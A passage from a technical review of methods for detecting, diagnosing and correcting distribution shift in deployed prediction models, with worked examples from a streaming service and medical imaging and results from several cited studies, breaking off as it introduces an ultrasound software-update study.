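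One of their tests uses the outputs of the model already in use. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the predicted probability in the old and new data. At the streaming service, the share of subscribers with a predicted risk of 5% or less falls from 80% to 40%, a gap of 0.4, which is far more than chance would produce with 1,000 subscribers.

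Another test, *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), compares many features at once. It gives each pair of images a similarity score, which is close to 1 if their features nearly match and close to 0 if they are far apart. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same distribution, images from different sets are as similar as images from the same set, and the result is close to zero. The analyst shuffles the images between the two sets many times and recalculates the result each time to find out how large it could be by chance alone.

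The test on model outputs did best overall and worked for many shifts other than changes in class frequency. Rabanser and colleagues warn that reducing an image to a few numbers can hide a shift, although they expect this to be very rare unless someone is trying to evade detection.

A shift detector's alarm does not identify the cause of the shift. In *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021) simulated ten types of shift in 21 tabular datasets. For some shifts they added random noise to the features, as a worse instrument would, and for others they removed cases of one class, as if a condition had become rarer. The most accurate detector overall combined a test on the model's outputs with tests on the individual features, but it raised the same alarm for noise as for removed cases. They also proved that the output test becomes less sensitive to some changes in class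 frequency as the model becomes less accurate.

### Separating disease frequency from image appearance

Output tests and feature tests tend to detect different shifts. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (preprint 2024, revised version published September 2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues use this difference to identify the type of shift.

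Their feature test is MMD, applied to features from a neural network that learned from ordinary photographs without labels. Such a network summarises the whole image, whereas one trained to find pneumonia keeps mainly what helps it find pneumonia. For Spanish chest X-rays, with 1,000 images in each test set, Roschewitz and colleagues give these detection rates:

| Simulated shift | Test on outputs | Test on features |
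|---|---|---|
| More pneumonia | 100% | 65% |
| Fewer women | 5% | 100% |
| Different mix of scanners | 75% | 100% |

The two tests together detected nearly all the shifts. If either finds a difference, the analyst goes on to identify its type:

1. Estimate how common the disease is among the new images, using only the model's predictions.
2. Resample the labelled reference images to match. If 4% of the reference images show pneumonia and the estimate for the new images is 20%, the resampled set contains 20%.
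3. Compare the features of the resampled images with those of the new ones. If they no longer differ, the verdict is prevalence shift alone.
4. If the features still differ, the appearance of the images has changed. Compare the outputs as well. If they differed at first but match after resampling, the verdict is a mixed shift, in which disease frequency and appearance have both changed. Otherwise the verdict is covariate shift alone.

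The estimate in step 1 depends on the label-shift assumption that images with a given diagnosis look as they did before. The preprint misstates this as a fixed chance of disease given the image, and the published version has the correct condition. Both versions also define the ratio to be estimated upside down. It should be the new frequency divided by the reference frequency, so in the example it is 20/4 = 5 for pneumonia and 80/96 = 0.83 for its absence. If p(i|x) is the model's predicted probability of class i for case x, the correct ratios w satisfy this equation for every class:

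average over new cases of [p(i|x) / Σ wⱼ p(j|x), summed over the classes j] = reference frequency of class i

The procedure can fail when there are few features, as in the streaming service example. The equation gives a ratio of 7.29 for people who leave and 0.14 for people who stay. These ratios put the share of leavers at 87%, the same as the earlier label-shift estimate. Resampling the reference data to that share makes 60% of people inactive, which matches the new data. No difference remains, so the diagnosis is prevalence shift, which is wrong whether people are listening less or the join has failed.

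Images give the procedure more information. If only disease frequency changes, the new data has the same kinds of healthy and diseased images as the old data, in different proportions. A new scanner usually alters images in ways that changing these proportions can't reproduce, so a difference remains after resampling.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the procedure on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. They simulated each shift by choosing which real images entered the test set. For example, they reduced one of two scanners' share of the X-rays from 42% to 25%. They repeated every test 200 times with new random samples and counted how often the procedure was right.

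| Shift | Preprint (2024) | Published version (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 85% with 500 images, 95% with 1,000 | 91% with 500 images |
| Covariate | 89% with 500 images (scanners or sites only) | 87% with 500 images (scanners, sites and gender) |
| Mixed | 85% with 1,000 images | 75% with 500 images |

For mammograms, the rows for 500 images use 250 examinations of four images each. The published version omits one of the preprint's two chest X-ray collections, which may explain some of the differences between the two versions. In the published results of Roschewitz and colleagues, the method misidentifies about one in four mixed shifts with 500 images.

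In the preprint, the method identified acquisition shift in retinal photographs every time with only 250 images, but this success may have little to do with equipment. The photographs come from three collections, made in the United States, India and France with devices ranging from high-quality cameras to phones. Changing the mix of collections changes the patients as well as the cameras, but the result is labeled an acquisition shift in the experiment.

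In comments published alongside the paper, a reviewer argued that a change in a model's outputs might reflect poor performance on unfamiliar images rather than a change in disease frequency. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that they compare image features for this reason. That helps with step 3, but the estimate of disease frequency still comes from the model's predictions. If a new scanner makes healthy lungs look slightly diseased, the model predicts more pneumonia and the estimated frequency rises. Resampling to that frequency may make the outputs match the original outputs again, and the method would then report a mixed shift even though pneumonia is no more common than before. This is a practical concern, because a different mix of scanners alone changed the outputs noticeably in three-quarters of the tests.

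The main limitation, which Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population. In their own experiments, the correct verdict is "covariate shift" both when the share of women falls and when the mix of scanners changes. The method therefore separates disease frequency from image appearance, and either can change for both kinds of reason:

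| Verdict | Possible real-world change | Possible collection change |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | Pneumonia becomes more common | A registry enrols fewer healthy people for each patient |
| Covariate shift | More of the patients are men | The hospital buys a new scanner |
| Mixed shift | An epidemic brings more pneumonia and older patients | A new scanner arrives just as the hospital changes whom it scans |

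Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding statistics on metadata such as patients' age and gender. A record of which scanner took each image would help most directly in distinguishing a change in equipment from a change in patients. But they point out that metadata can reveal changes only in recorded attributes.

### Dividing a change among causal mechanisms

Other methods try to trace a change to particular variables. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. If the graph is correct, the joint distribution is a product with one term for each variable:

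P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁|its direct causes) × … × P(Xₙ|its direct causes)

They call each term a *causal mechanism*. Mechanisms often change independently, and sometimes only a few change, so it makes sense to ask how much each contributed to a shift.

To identify the source of a shift, the analyst replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones step by step and records how the variable of interest responds. As *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) explains, a replacement alters the variables downstream if the mechanism has changed and has no effect otherwise. The size of each effect can depend on the order of the replacements. The usual solution is the *Shapley value* from game theory, which averages each mechanism's effect over all possible orders.

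Suppose an analyst at the streaming service draws one arrow, from recorded listening to departure. The graph then has two mechanisms: the distribution of listening records and the risk of leaving that goes with each record. After the failed join, the four combinations give these departure rates:

| | Old risks (5% and 40%) | New risks (5% and 16.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old records (20% inactive) | 12% | 7.3% |
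| New records (60% inactive) | 26% | 12% |

Replacing the records first adds 14 percentage points, and introducing the new risks then subtracts 14. In the other order, the new risks subtract 4.7 points and the records then add 4.7. Averaged over the two orders, the records contribute +9.3 points and the risks −9.3.

Taken literally, this means that many subscribers have lost interest and that inactive subscribers have become more loyal. Neither is true here, but both would be true in the earlier example, where a cheaper subscription offsets a real decline. The recorded numbers are the same in both cases, so no calculation on this graph can distinguish them.

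In 2023, Zhang and colleagues extended the approach from changes in a variable to changes in a model's performance. Their method also needs a known causal graph. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), Singh, Xia and colleagues object that analysts often don't have one, and propose a method that works without it.

### Finding which patients and which variables are affected

Singh and colleagues' method, called SHIFT, starts by splitting the change in a model's average error into two parts:

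change in average error = [E₁(Z₀) − E₀(Z₀)] + E₁(Z₁ − Z₀)

Z₀ and Z₁ are the model's expected errors for a case with given features at the old and new sites, and E₀ and E₁ are averages over the cases at those sites. The part in square brackets comes from covariate shift, a different mix of recorded features. The last part comes from a different relation between features and outcomes, which they call outcome shift and most authors call concept shift.

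An average can hide a large decline in a small group, so SHIFT first tests whether either part has caused a large decline in any subgroup. The user sets the minimum size for both the subgroup and the decline. If there is such a subgroup, SHIFT tests whether a change in one variable or a small set of variables could explain its decline. It flags a variable if the data are compatible with that explanation. A flag is therefore weak evidence, and with little data the method may flag variables unrelated to the decline.

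In one simulation, Singh and colleagues reduced one feature's effect on the outcome from 0.8 to 0.2 and another's from 0.5 to 0.4. The model's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.9%. SHIFT correctly flagged the first feature, which caused most of the drop, and did not flag the second, whose change was too small to matter.

The simulation treats this as a change in the world, but a collection fault could produce much the same data. If a table join attached some patients' test results to the wrong patients, the overall distribution of results would stay the same, but their link to the outcome would weaken. SHIFT would flag the test as the source of an outcome shift. The analyst would know which column to check, but not that the join was at fault.

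One of Singh and colleagues' real-world experiments involved a difference in data collection. They took a model that predicts unplanned 30-day readmission of heart-failure patients and transferred it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats people whether or not they can pay. The test data contained 7,468 records from the academic hospital and 6,515 from the safety-net hospital, with 27 features. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points overall. In one subgroup, which made up 41.8% of the records at the new hospital, covariate shift accounted for a fall of 15.4 points.

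The number of emergency-department visits was the leading explanation for both covariate shift and outcome shift. Singh and colleagues note that when the same variable explains both, its definition may have changed. They checked the data and found that the hospitals' visit counts came from different extraction procedures. After they corrected this, covariate shift no longer caused a statistically significant fall in accuracy in any subgroup.

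The double flag fits the theory. The failed join at the streaming service also changed both the distribution of records and the risk associated with them. But a real difference between patients can change both too. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues describe the decline among patients with many emergency visits as expected, because people use the emergency department for very different reasons at a safety-net hospital. This would change both how often patients visit and what a visit indicates about their health. Both explanations may be partly right, since Singh and colleagues report the improvement only for covariate shift.

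SHIFT narrowed the search to one of 27 variables, and checking the extraction procedure then revealed the difference in collection. The corrected data provide stronger evidence than SHIFT's flag because they change the recording while keeping the patients the same. Without the check, a team might have accepted the plausible explanation about the patients and retrained the model on incompatible visit counts.

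### Explaining a change in predictions

In *SHAPSHIFT*, Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) explain changes in a model's average prediction. Their method needs neither outcomes nor a causal graph, so a team could use it before it learns whether the predictions were right.

The method is simplest for a single decision tree, which uses a series of yes-or-no questions to reach a prediction for each case. In a loan model, the first question might be whether an applicant has a job and the next, for those who do, whether they earn less than $50,000. The average prediction can change only if the share of "yes" answers to some question has changed. Bewley and colleagues calculate a Shapley value for each of these shares.

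The experiments use conditional shares, such as the share of employed applicants who have low incomes, because an analyst can change one without altering the others. The shares of all applicants with each combination of job and income must add up to 100%, so changing one forces an arbitrary change in the rest.

For a model made of many trees, the method analyses each tree and keeps the one that accounts for most of the change. For a neural network, it builds a small tree for this purpose. In both cases, it also reports how much of the change remains unexplained.

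Bewley and colleagues tested the method on US census data, using 50 pairs of states and years for each of five prediction tasks, or 250 shifts. For every type of model, less than 6% of the change in predictions remained unexplained on average. A low percentage means that the listed shares account for nearly all of the change, but the cause can still be unknown. At the streaming service, the method would attribute the whole increase in predicted departures, from 12% to 26%, to the larger share of subscribers recorded as inactive, leaving 0% unexplained, whether the decline in activity was real or the join had failed.

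Another of their experiments leads to the same difficulty. They trained a forest of 100 trees to predict whether breast masses were malignant and compared cases reported in January 1989 with later ones, up to November 1991. The average predicted malignancy rate was 25.3 percentage points lower in the later cases. The best tree explained all but 0.4% of this drop, mostly by an increase in cases with a low score for normal nucleoli, a feature of the cell nucleus. In discussing the method's limitations, Bewley and colleagues ask whether this reflects a biological difference or a change in the testing regime, and conclude that answering would take a causal model of the domain.

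### Adding the collection process to the graph

A method whose graph contains only recorded variables does not represent the collection process separately. A fault in that process appears as a change in a recorded variable, in that variable's relation to the outcome, or in both. A team can use attribution to decide where to look, but attribution cannot show that the change came from a collection fault.

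This changes if a variable describes the collection process. Suppose the streaming service adds the join indicator to the graph and draws an arrow from it to recorded listening. After the failed join, the share of unmatched records rises from 0% to 50%, but the inactive share among matched records is still 20% and the software still writes a zero for every unmatched record. The method therefore attributes the whole rise in recorded inactivity, from 20% to 60%, to the join. After a real decline in listening, every record is still matched but the inactive share among matched records rises to 60%, so the method attributes the rise to listening.

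A hospital could include the scanner model in the same way, but it would need images from both scanners in its reference data. The hospital can't know in advance how a new scanner would have shown last year's patients, whereas the streaming service knows what its software writes for an unmatched record. If the hospital replaces its only scanner overnight, the old data contain no images from the new one, so the analyst cannot calculate the effect of changing the scanner alone.

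The methods of Singh and colleagues and of Bewley and colleagues need similar overlap. Singh and colleagues assume that every kind of case at the new site also occurs at the old one. Bewley and colleagues cannot analyse a tree unless cases from both periods reach every question in it. The Spanish X-ray collection happens to provide overlap, because images from both scanners appear throughout. An analyst would still need to know how the hospital assigned patients to scanners, or they could mistake a difference between patients for a difference between scanners. Scanning some patients on both scanners would avoid this problem.

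## Experiments on estimating the damage and repairing it

After tracing a shift to a broken join or a new scanner, a team still has to decide how urgent the repair is. Some faults ruin a predictor and others barely affect it. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest and colleagues try to estimate the damage before any outcomes arrive. One of their measures is the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of predicted leavers who do leave) and recall (the share of actual leavers whom the model catches):

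F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### Two estimators that fail in opposite cases

Importance weighting estimates a model's current F1 score from reweighted reference data. *Optimal transport* instead pairs each new case with an old one, making the total distance within pairs as small as possible, and then copies the old case's label to the new one.

Suppose three subscribers listened for 2, 10 and 20 hours in the reference month, and only the first left. The current records show 0, 1 and 8 hours. Optimal transport pairs 0 with 2, 1 with 10, and 8 with 20, because this gives the smallest total squared distance, so only the subscriber with 0 hours gets the label "left". The subscriber with 1 hour has a total close to that of the one who left before, but optimal transport treats this person as a 10-hour listener whose record has lost nine hours. That is right if the recording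 has failed, but probably wrong if people are listening less.

With larger groups, the method can divide a case among several partners. It minimises

total cost = Σ π(i, j) × distance(i, j)², summed over all pairs

where π(i, j) is the share of the data that links old case i to new case j.

Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) proposed this estimator for monitoring models in use, in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*. They call a shift "label-preserving" if the chance of each outcome stays nearly the same when an old case turns into its new version. They prove that if that chance changes by at most ε and the loss on each case lies between 0 and 1, the estimated average loss is within 2ε of the true one. The proof takes the link between old and new versions as given. When they altered images to mimic dirt on a lens, fog and other camera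 problems, more than 85% of the copied labels were correct for every type of alteration.

The assumption concerns outcomes, so it can also hold after some real-world changes. Decker and colleagues trained a model to recognise spoken digits using only men's voices, then tested it on women's. The speakers were different, but the correct label for a spoken "three" was the same. The assumption is less likely to hold for customer data, because people who listen less are more likely to cancel.

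Leest and colleagues compared the two estimators on public data from KKBOX, a music-streaming service. In one scenario, they sampled more low-activity users for the current data. In another, they imitated a failed join by setting the activity of a random half of users to zero, and in a third they did both. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score over 30 random draws.

| What changed | Assuming the old F1 score still holds | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
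|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator is accurate for one source of shift and worse than no adjustment for the other. When both sources changed, the old score was the most accurate of the three estimates, which suggests that the two changes partly cancelled out, though a team could not count on that.

### Reproducing the shift on old data

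The alternative that Leest and colleagues propose is to recreate both changes in the reference data, where the outcomes are known:

1. Reproduce the collection fault. If 60% of ages are missing from the current records and the software fills each gap with 33, replace a random 60% of the ages in the reference data with 33.
2. Reproduce the real-world change. Reweight the reference records so that variables the fault cannot affect, such as country and listening activity, have the same distribution as in the current data.
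3. Run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes, counting each record according to its weight.

In a small worked example, German users and light listeners have become more common. A Dutch user with an activity count of 21 therefore gets a weight of 0.55, and a German user with a count of 5 gets 1.65.

The variables in step 2 serve as negative controls. If the fault affects records at random and the pipeline marks which ones, a team can also use the faulty columns from the unaffected records. The weights capture only the part of the real-world change that shows in the variables used for weighting. For instance, if activity data are stale, weighting by country and age will not reveal a drop in listening among people of the same country and age.

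The same procedure can estimate how much a repair would help. The team runs the test once with every known fault in place and once with a single fault removed, using the current population weights both times. The difference between the two scores is the estimated *repair gain*.

Step 1 depends on what the pipeline records about its own operation. Leest and colleagues define it for six faults:

| Fault | What the pipeline has to record | How to reproduce the fault in the reference data |
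|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Which values were blank before the software filled them in | Blank more values to match the current rate, then fill them in the same way |
| Failed join | Whether each record found its match | Blank all the features from that table together |
| Stale snapshot | The age of the stored summary | Swap in an older summary of the same age |
| Event lag | How far processing has fallen behind | Drop the latest events and recompute the totals |
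| Changed mapping | Source values next to the features derived from them | Give each old source value the feature value it would get now |
| Workflow update | Which software version handled each record | Recompute a group of features under the new version for the same share of records |

### How accurate the estimates were

The experiments used 15 real datasets in which the population already differed between the reference and current data. Twelve came from TableShift, a benchmark that divides each dataset by a variable such as region or source of hospital admission. The other three were the KKBOX subscriptions, taxi trips whose duration the model had to predict, and LendingClub loans issued between 2007 and 2018. Leest and colleagues then added the six faults at two levels of severity. For example, a join failed for 25% or 50% of records, and a snapshot was 7 or 14 days old.

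The experiments used linear models, boosted decision trees and neural networks. The table shows the average error of each estimate, multiplied by 100. The estimates are of the F1 score, except for taxi trips, where the models predict the logarithm of the duration and the estimates are of their mean absolute error.

| Data and fault | Old score | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Steps 1 and 3 only | Steps 2 and 3 only | All steps |
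|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing fields and failed joins** | | | | | | |
| TableShift | 4.81 | 3.99 | 12.22 | 3.95 | 3.80 | 2.63 |
| Subscriptions | 11.21 | 9.87 | 15.71 | 10.23 | 9.51 | 6.84 |
| Taxi trips | 3.82 | 3.58 | 12.70 | 1.42 | 3.57 | 1.18 |
| Loans | 2.90 | 3.45 | 4.22 | 3.08 | 3.29 | 3.39 |
| **Stale snapshots or event lag** | | | | | | |
| Subscriptions | 11.37 | 16.96 | 16.22 | 11.57 | 9.02 | 8.46 |
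| Taxi trips | 1.67 | 1.54 | 13.40 | 1.46 | 1.49 | 1.30 |
| **Changed mappings and workflow updates** | | | | | | |
| TableShift | 4.53 | 3.71 | 12.28 | 4.00 | 3.62 | 2.70 |
| Subscriptions | 11.30 | 10.18 | 16.74 | 11.28 | 8.32 | 7.56 |
| Taxi trips | 13.09 | 12.83 | 12.65 | 1.99 | 12.85 | 1.37 |
| Loans | 3.33 | 3.48 | 4.64 | 3.18 | 3.77 | 3.41 |

Leest and colleagues also measured accuracy and the area under the curve (and two other measures for taxi trips), which makes 30 combinations of data, fault type and measure. The full method had the lowest error in 27 of them. For the F1 score on loans, keeping the old score was better under missing data, and reproducing the fault without reweighting was better under changed mappings. For the area under the curve on subscriptions with stale snapshots, importance weighting had an error of 6.43, compared with 6.55 for the full method.

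Which step mattered more depended on the data. For taxi trips with a changed mapping, reproducing the fault removed most of the error, while reweighting alone removed almost none. The reverse was true for the subscription data, presumably because the subscribers had changed more. The F1 estimates for that data were still off by 7 to 8 points on average, a large error for a team deciding whether to switch a model off.

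Reweighting improved the estimates of repair gain in all 30 combinations. With missing data in the subscriptions, the error in the estimated F1 gain was 3.25 points if a team assumed that repairs achieve nothing, 2.36 if it reproduced the fault in the old population, and 1.55 if it also accounted for the current population. The errors in the estimated F1 and accuracy gains grew as the two populations became more different, because the unaffected variables captured only part of the difference.

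A team will rarely know about every fault. In another experiment, Leest and colleagues introduced four faults at once and let the method reproduce only some of them. The method's errors shrank steadily as the number of identified faults rose. Even with only one of the four identified, it estimated current performance better than importance weighting on every dataset and measure. The experiments didn't test what happens when a team blames the wrong fault.

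### Deciding what to repair first

Leest and colleagues also simulated twelve weeks of monitoring at the streaming service, with five temporary faults. Each prediction's true outcome arrived after 37 days, because the model predicts seven days before a subscription expires and a user counts as lost after 30 days without renewing.

In week 6, the join to the table of user profiles failed for a substantial share of records, but repairing it would have helped little. A changed mapping of payment methods did more harm. By week 9, the most damaging fault was an update that changed the currency units of payment features. The full method ranked repairing this fault first, although it underestimated the benefit. Without reweighting, the repair seemed to make the model slightly worse. An alarm that ranks faults by the number of records they affect would have directed engineers to the failed join.

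In week 12, refreshing the stale activity data would have raised precision but lowered recall enough to reduce the F1 score. For example, if precision goes from 0.50 to 0.60 and recall from 0.60 to 0.45, F1 drops from 0.55 to 0.51. A company that values precision more than recall might still want that repair.

The method also missed a sharp decline in week 8. The decline occurred even without the added faults, and the share of users who left nearly doubled at the same time. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause, but it may have been a concept shift, which reweighting by input variables cannot reproduce.

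All of this evidence comes from simulated faults, which the method identified correctly except in the test with four faults. In the main experiments, missing values and failed joins also occurred at random. Real joins often fail for a particular kind of record, and a team that blanks reference records at random would then misjudge the damage. Leest and colleagues add that their pipelines were simple, and that the original datasets may contain unnoticed collection changes, which would count as population changes in the experiments. They have not yet tried the method on a working system.

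### Realigning a model's scores

A hospital often can't see what a scanner's software does to an image. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) therefore corrected the model's scores without changing the images or the model. They call their method *unsupervised prediction alignment* (UPA).

A breast-cancer model gives each mammogram a score, and the hospital flags scores above a threshold. A new scanner can push all the scores up or down without changing their order. The model then ranks patients as well as before, but the old threshold flags too many or too few of them. UPA collects scores from the new scanner and replaces each one with the score that had the same percentile on the old scanner:

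aligned score = F_old⁻¹(F_new(score))

Here F_new gives the share of new-scanner scores at or below a given value, and F_old⁻¹ returns the old-scanner score with that share at or below it. Suppose 20% of scores exceeded the threshold of 0.5 on the old scanner, but 20% exceed 0.7 on the new one. A score of 0.7 then becomes 0.5, and the hospital again flags 20%.

Roschewitz and colleagues used images from a Hologic scanner to set the model's threshold so that sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) equalled specificity (the share of healthy images not flagged). They then applied the model to images from three other manufacturers' scanners and calculated Youden's index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1.

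| Scanner | Country | Youden's index before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (IMS Giotto) | Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| C (Siemens) | UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| D (GE Healthcare) | UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The index doesn't reflect the full effect on scanners C and D. A model with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity has the same index, 0.6, as one with 80% of each, but it misses half as many cancers and raises more false alarms. The balance between sensitivity and specificity had shifted on every new scanner, and alignment largely restored it. For scanner B, the country changed along with the equipment, so the low starting value may not be due to the scanner alone.

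About 250 cases, with four images each, were enough to fit the alignment. Results were close to their best with 500 cases, which many screening sites collect within days. Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software update by sharpening the images from the original scanner. The balance between sensitivity and specificity changed abruptly, and UPA soon restored it. They refitted the alignment every week using the previous two weeks of images, so during the first week after the update it still relied entirely on pre-update images.

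The team's affiliations include Kheiron Medical Technologies, which develops AI for breast screening and has a commercial interest in models that keep working when hospitals change scanners. The team has published the model's scores, so outside researchers can check the calculations, but commercial licences prevent it from sharing the Hungarian and UK mammograms used for testing.

### When the disease really has become more common

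UPA makes the new scores follow the old distribution, whatever caused the difference. If scores rise because more people are ill, UPA removes the increase as if a scanner had inflated the scores.

The harm depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and 20% of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. It flags 160 of the 200 who are ill and 160 of the 800 who are not, or 320 in total. If an epidemic doubles the share with pneumonia to 40%, the unaligned model flags 320 ill patients and 120 others, or 440 in total. UPA brings the total back to 320, so 120 people lose an alert, and some of them have pneumonia. In a screening programme where 2% have cancer, doubling that share would raise the number of alerts only from 212 to 224, so UPA would remove 12.

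Roschewitz and colleagues explicitly assume that the disease is about as common as before, which they consider reasonable for screening. If a hospital knows the new frequency, it can resample the reference cases to match. If it doesn't know why the scores have shifted, they advise against correcting them automatically without further investigation, and suggest waiting a few days so that staff can look for other causes. They also tested UPA on tissue slides from several hospitals, but exactly half the images from each hospital showed cancer, so the test satisfied the assumption by design.

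Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, tested UPA independently and deliberately broke the assumption. Their models decide whether a cell in a breast-tumour slide is dividing. They trained small networks to imitate much larger ones, using slides from two scanners, and tested them on a third. To change the frequency of dividing cells, they removed cells of one kind at random. These are the F1 scores of one small network, averaged over the three possible test scanners:

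| Share of dividing cells | No correction | UPA | Adjustment to the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (35% to 43%) | 0.725 | 0.760 | 0.762 |
| 20% | 0.609 | 0.566 | 0.646 |
| 60% | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.832 |

UPA helped when only the scanner had changed. When the frequency changed as well, in either direction, it did worse than no correction.

Gao and colleagues also tried three methods with the reverse assumption, which attribute any change in the scores to a change in frequency. On one scanner, 35% of cells were dividing, but the small network flagged only 21%, and the three methods estimated the true share at between 4% and 9%. The methods wrongly attributed the scanner's effect to a lower frequency of dividing cells, and the resulting correction lowered the average F1 score to between 0.52 and 0.55. One of them solves the same equation that the shift-identification procedure for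 chest X-rays uses to estimate disease frequency, which gives some support to the concern that a new scanner can distort that estimate.

The last column of the table shows the results of their own remedy. They ran the large model on the same new images and shifted the small network's scores by a constant, chosen to make the two models agree as closely as possible. Five unlabelled images were nearly enough. The adjustment still works when the frequency changes because the large model assesses the new cells directly, whereas UPA compares them with old ones. It works only as well as the large model does on images from the new scanner. The adjustment gained almost nothing with one of the four large models, whose own threshold was poorly set. The results cover only one type of tumour and three scanners.

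### Restoring the features inside a network

When a new instrument makes a model rank cases badly, realigning the scores can't fix the ranking, because it keeps the scores in the same order. The feature restoration of Eastwood and colleagues can change the order, because it adjusts the network itself until histograms of its internal features match saved ones. They found that it works better when it adjusts the early layers first and leaves the later ones intact for as long as possible. Early layers detect simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into shapes. If a camera only blurs or brightens the picture, relearning the edges should be enough.

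Eastwood and colleagues artificially distorted handwritten characters, which reduced a model's accuracy from 89.4% to 29.5%. Adjusting all the layers at once raised accuracy to 74.4%, and adjusting them from the bottom up raised it to 86.1%. Because they had clean and distorted versions of every character, which few real deployments offer, they could also compare the model's internal features for each pair. The average distance between those features fell from 3.2 to 1.2, which is direct evidence that the method had recovered much of what the network used to compute.

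A more realistic test used tissue slides from several hospitals. A model with 99.3% accuracy at its original hospital averaged 55.8% at four others, and feature restoration raised this to 89.7%. A simpler method, recomputing the averages and variances that the network uses to normalise its features, raised accuracy to 84.0% without any retraining. Feature restoration had a clearer advantage over the other methods when images were scarce.

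Eastwood and colleagues do not intend the method for concept shifts, such as a benchmark where "desk chair" refers to quite different objects in the two datasets. It can also fail when the network has learned a shortcut that doesn't exist in the new data. Even when only the data collection has changed, matching each feature's histogram separately doesn't guarantee that the features occur in the right combinations. The adjustment itself uses no labels, but Eastwood and colleagues chose some of its settings with labelled data from the new source, which a hospital with a new scanner would seldom have.

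Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Test-time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment*, found that feature restoration can worsen predictions when a network predicts a number instead of a category. They trained a network to predict a digit's value from photographs of house numbers, then applied it to handwritten digits. Its predictions explained 40.6% of the variation in the true values without adjustment and 36.9% after feature restoration.

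Their explanation is that such networks use few of their features. This one had 2,048 features, but their values varied in only 14 independent directions, so treating all the features alike gives too much weight to differences that hardly affect the output. Adachi and colleagues matched only the directions that vary, with extra weight on those that matter most for the prediction, and reached 51.1%. The experiment is a hard test for feature restoration because handwriting and photographed house numbers differ in more than how they were recorded.

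### Searching a short list of physical causes

A neural network has so many adjustable weights that it can match histograms in many ways, including wrong ones. Some recent work considers only changes that an instrument could physically undergo. *Correcting Sensor-Induced Distribution Drift with Wasserstein Adversarial Learning* (2026) does this for detectors in physics experiments by estimating a few physical parameters, such as how far a sensor has moved out of line or how much it has aged, that would account for the difference between old and new data. Engineers can then check the estimate against the hardware, which they can't do with thousands of altered network weights. The paper demonstrates the method on a simplified model of misaligned sensors and on a task involving the ageing of a calorimeter, a device that measures particles' energy.

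Wearable sensors have an even shorter list of possible changes. In *REFIT*, Tang (2026) considers models that recognise activities such as walking from a motion sensor worn on the wrist or elsewhere on the body. People move a watch to the other wrist or put a strap back on the wrong way round, so the model receives the same movements on different axes. A box-shaped sensor fits its strap in only 24 orientations, because any of its six faces can lie against the body and each can be turned in four directions. Switching wrists produces a mirror image, which reverses one axis of the accelerometer and the other two axes of the gyroscope.

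REFIT compares simple statistics of the user's data with those of the training data. The most useful is average acceleration, which mostly reflects gravity. Gravity always points down, so it serves as a fixed reference for every user. The method fits each type of change (rotation, mirror image, altered sensitivity and so on) to half of the user's data and measures how much of the mismatch it removes in the other half. REFIT selects the type that performs best and reverses that change before the data reach the model. If the statistics were already within the range of the training users, it changes nothing. But gravity indicates only how the sensor is tilted, and it also moves to a different sensor axis when someone spends the recorded hours lying down, which would be a real change in behaviour.

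Tang evaluated REFIT on ten public datasets, including some with recordings from both sides of the body and some in which people had reattached the sensors themselves. REFIT beat the methods that adapt the model without labels on every dataset and recovered most of the accuracy lost when a sensor was reattached differently.

REFIT also checks whether its repair worked. On labelled training data, it finds the confidence threshold at which the share of cases above the threshold equals the model's accuracy. The share of new cases above that threshold is its estimate of current accuracy. In Tang's tests, the estimate distinguished successful repairs from failed ones far better when computed after the correction than before it. A low estimate usually means that no turn or reflection explains the data, for instance because the sensor is now on a different part of the body. In that case, REFIT withholds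 its predictions and prompts the user to put the sensor back in place.

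## Before-and-after studies of changed instruments, records and populations

Most of the experiments described so far used faults that the researchers had created. Real changes often come with a date or a version number, such as the day a clinic updates its ultrasound software, so researchers can compare a predictor's performance before and after. The difficulty is that other things change too. If the streaming service replaces its play-counting software on 1 March and its model then gets worse,

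drop from February to March = effect of the new software + effect of everything else that changed

Paired measurement removes the last term. For example, the service could run February's listening events through both versions of the software. Without paired measurements, a staggered introduction is the next best option. A simple comparison of two periods is weaker because it cannot separate the two terms.

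### The same breast lesions under two versions of the software

Shear wave elastography is a form of ultrasound that measures how stiff tissue is. The machine sends a small vibration through a lump and measures how fast it travels. Vibrations travel faster in stiff tissue, and cancers tend to be stiff. A recent software update widened the range of speeds that one manufacturer's machines can report.

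In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) trained four models to identify malignant lumps, using data on 1,288 women at several centres whose lumps were all measured with the original software. They tested the models on 385 women at another clinic, where a physician had measured each lump twice with the original software and twice with the update.

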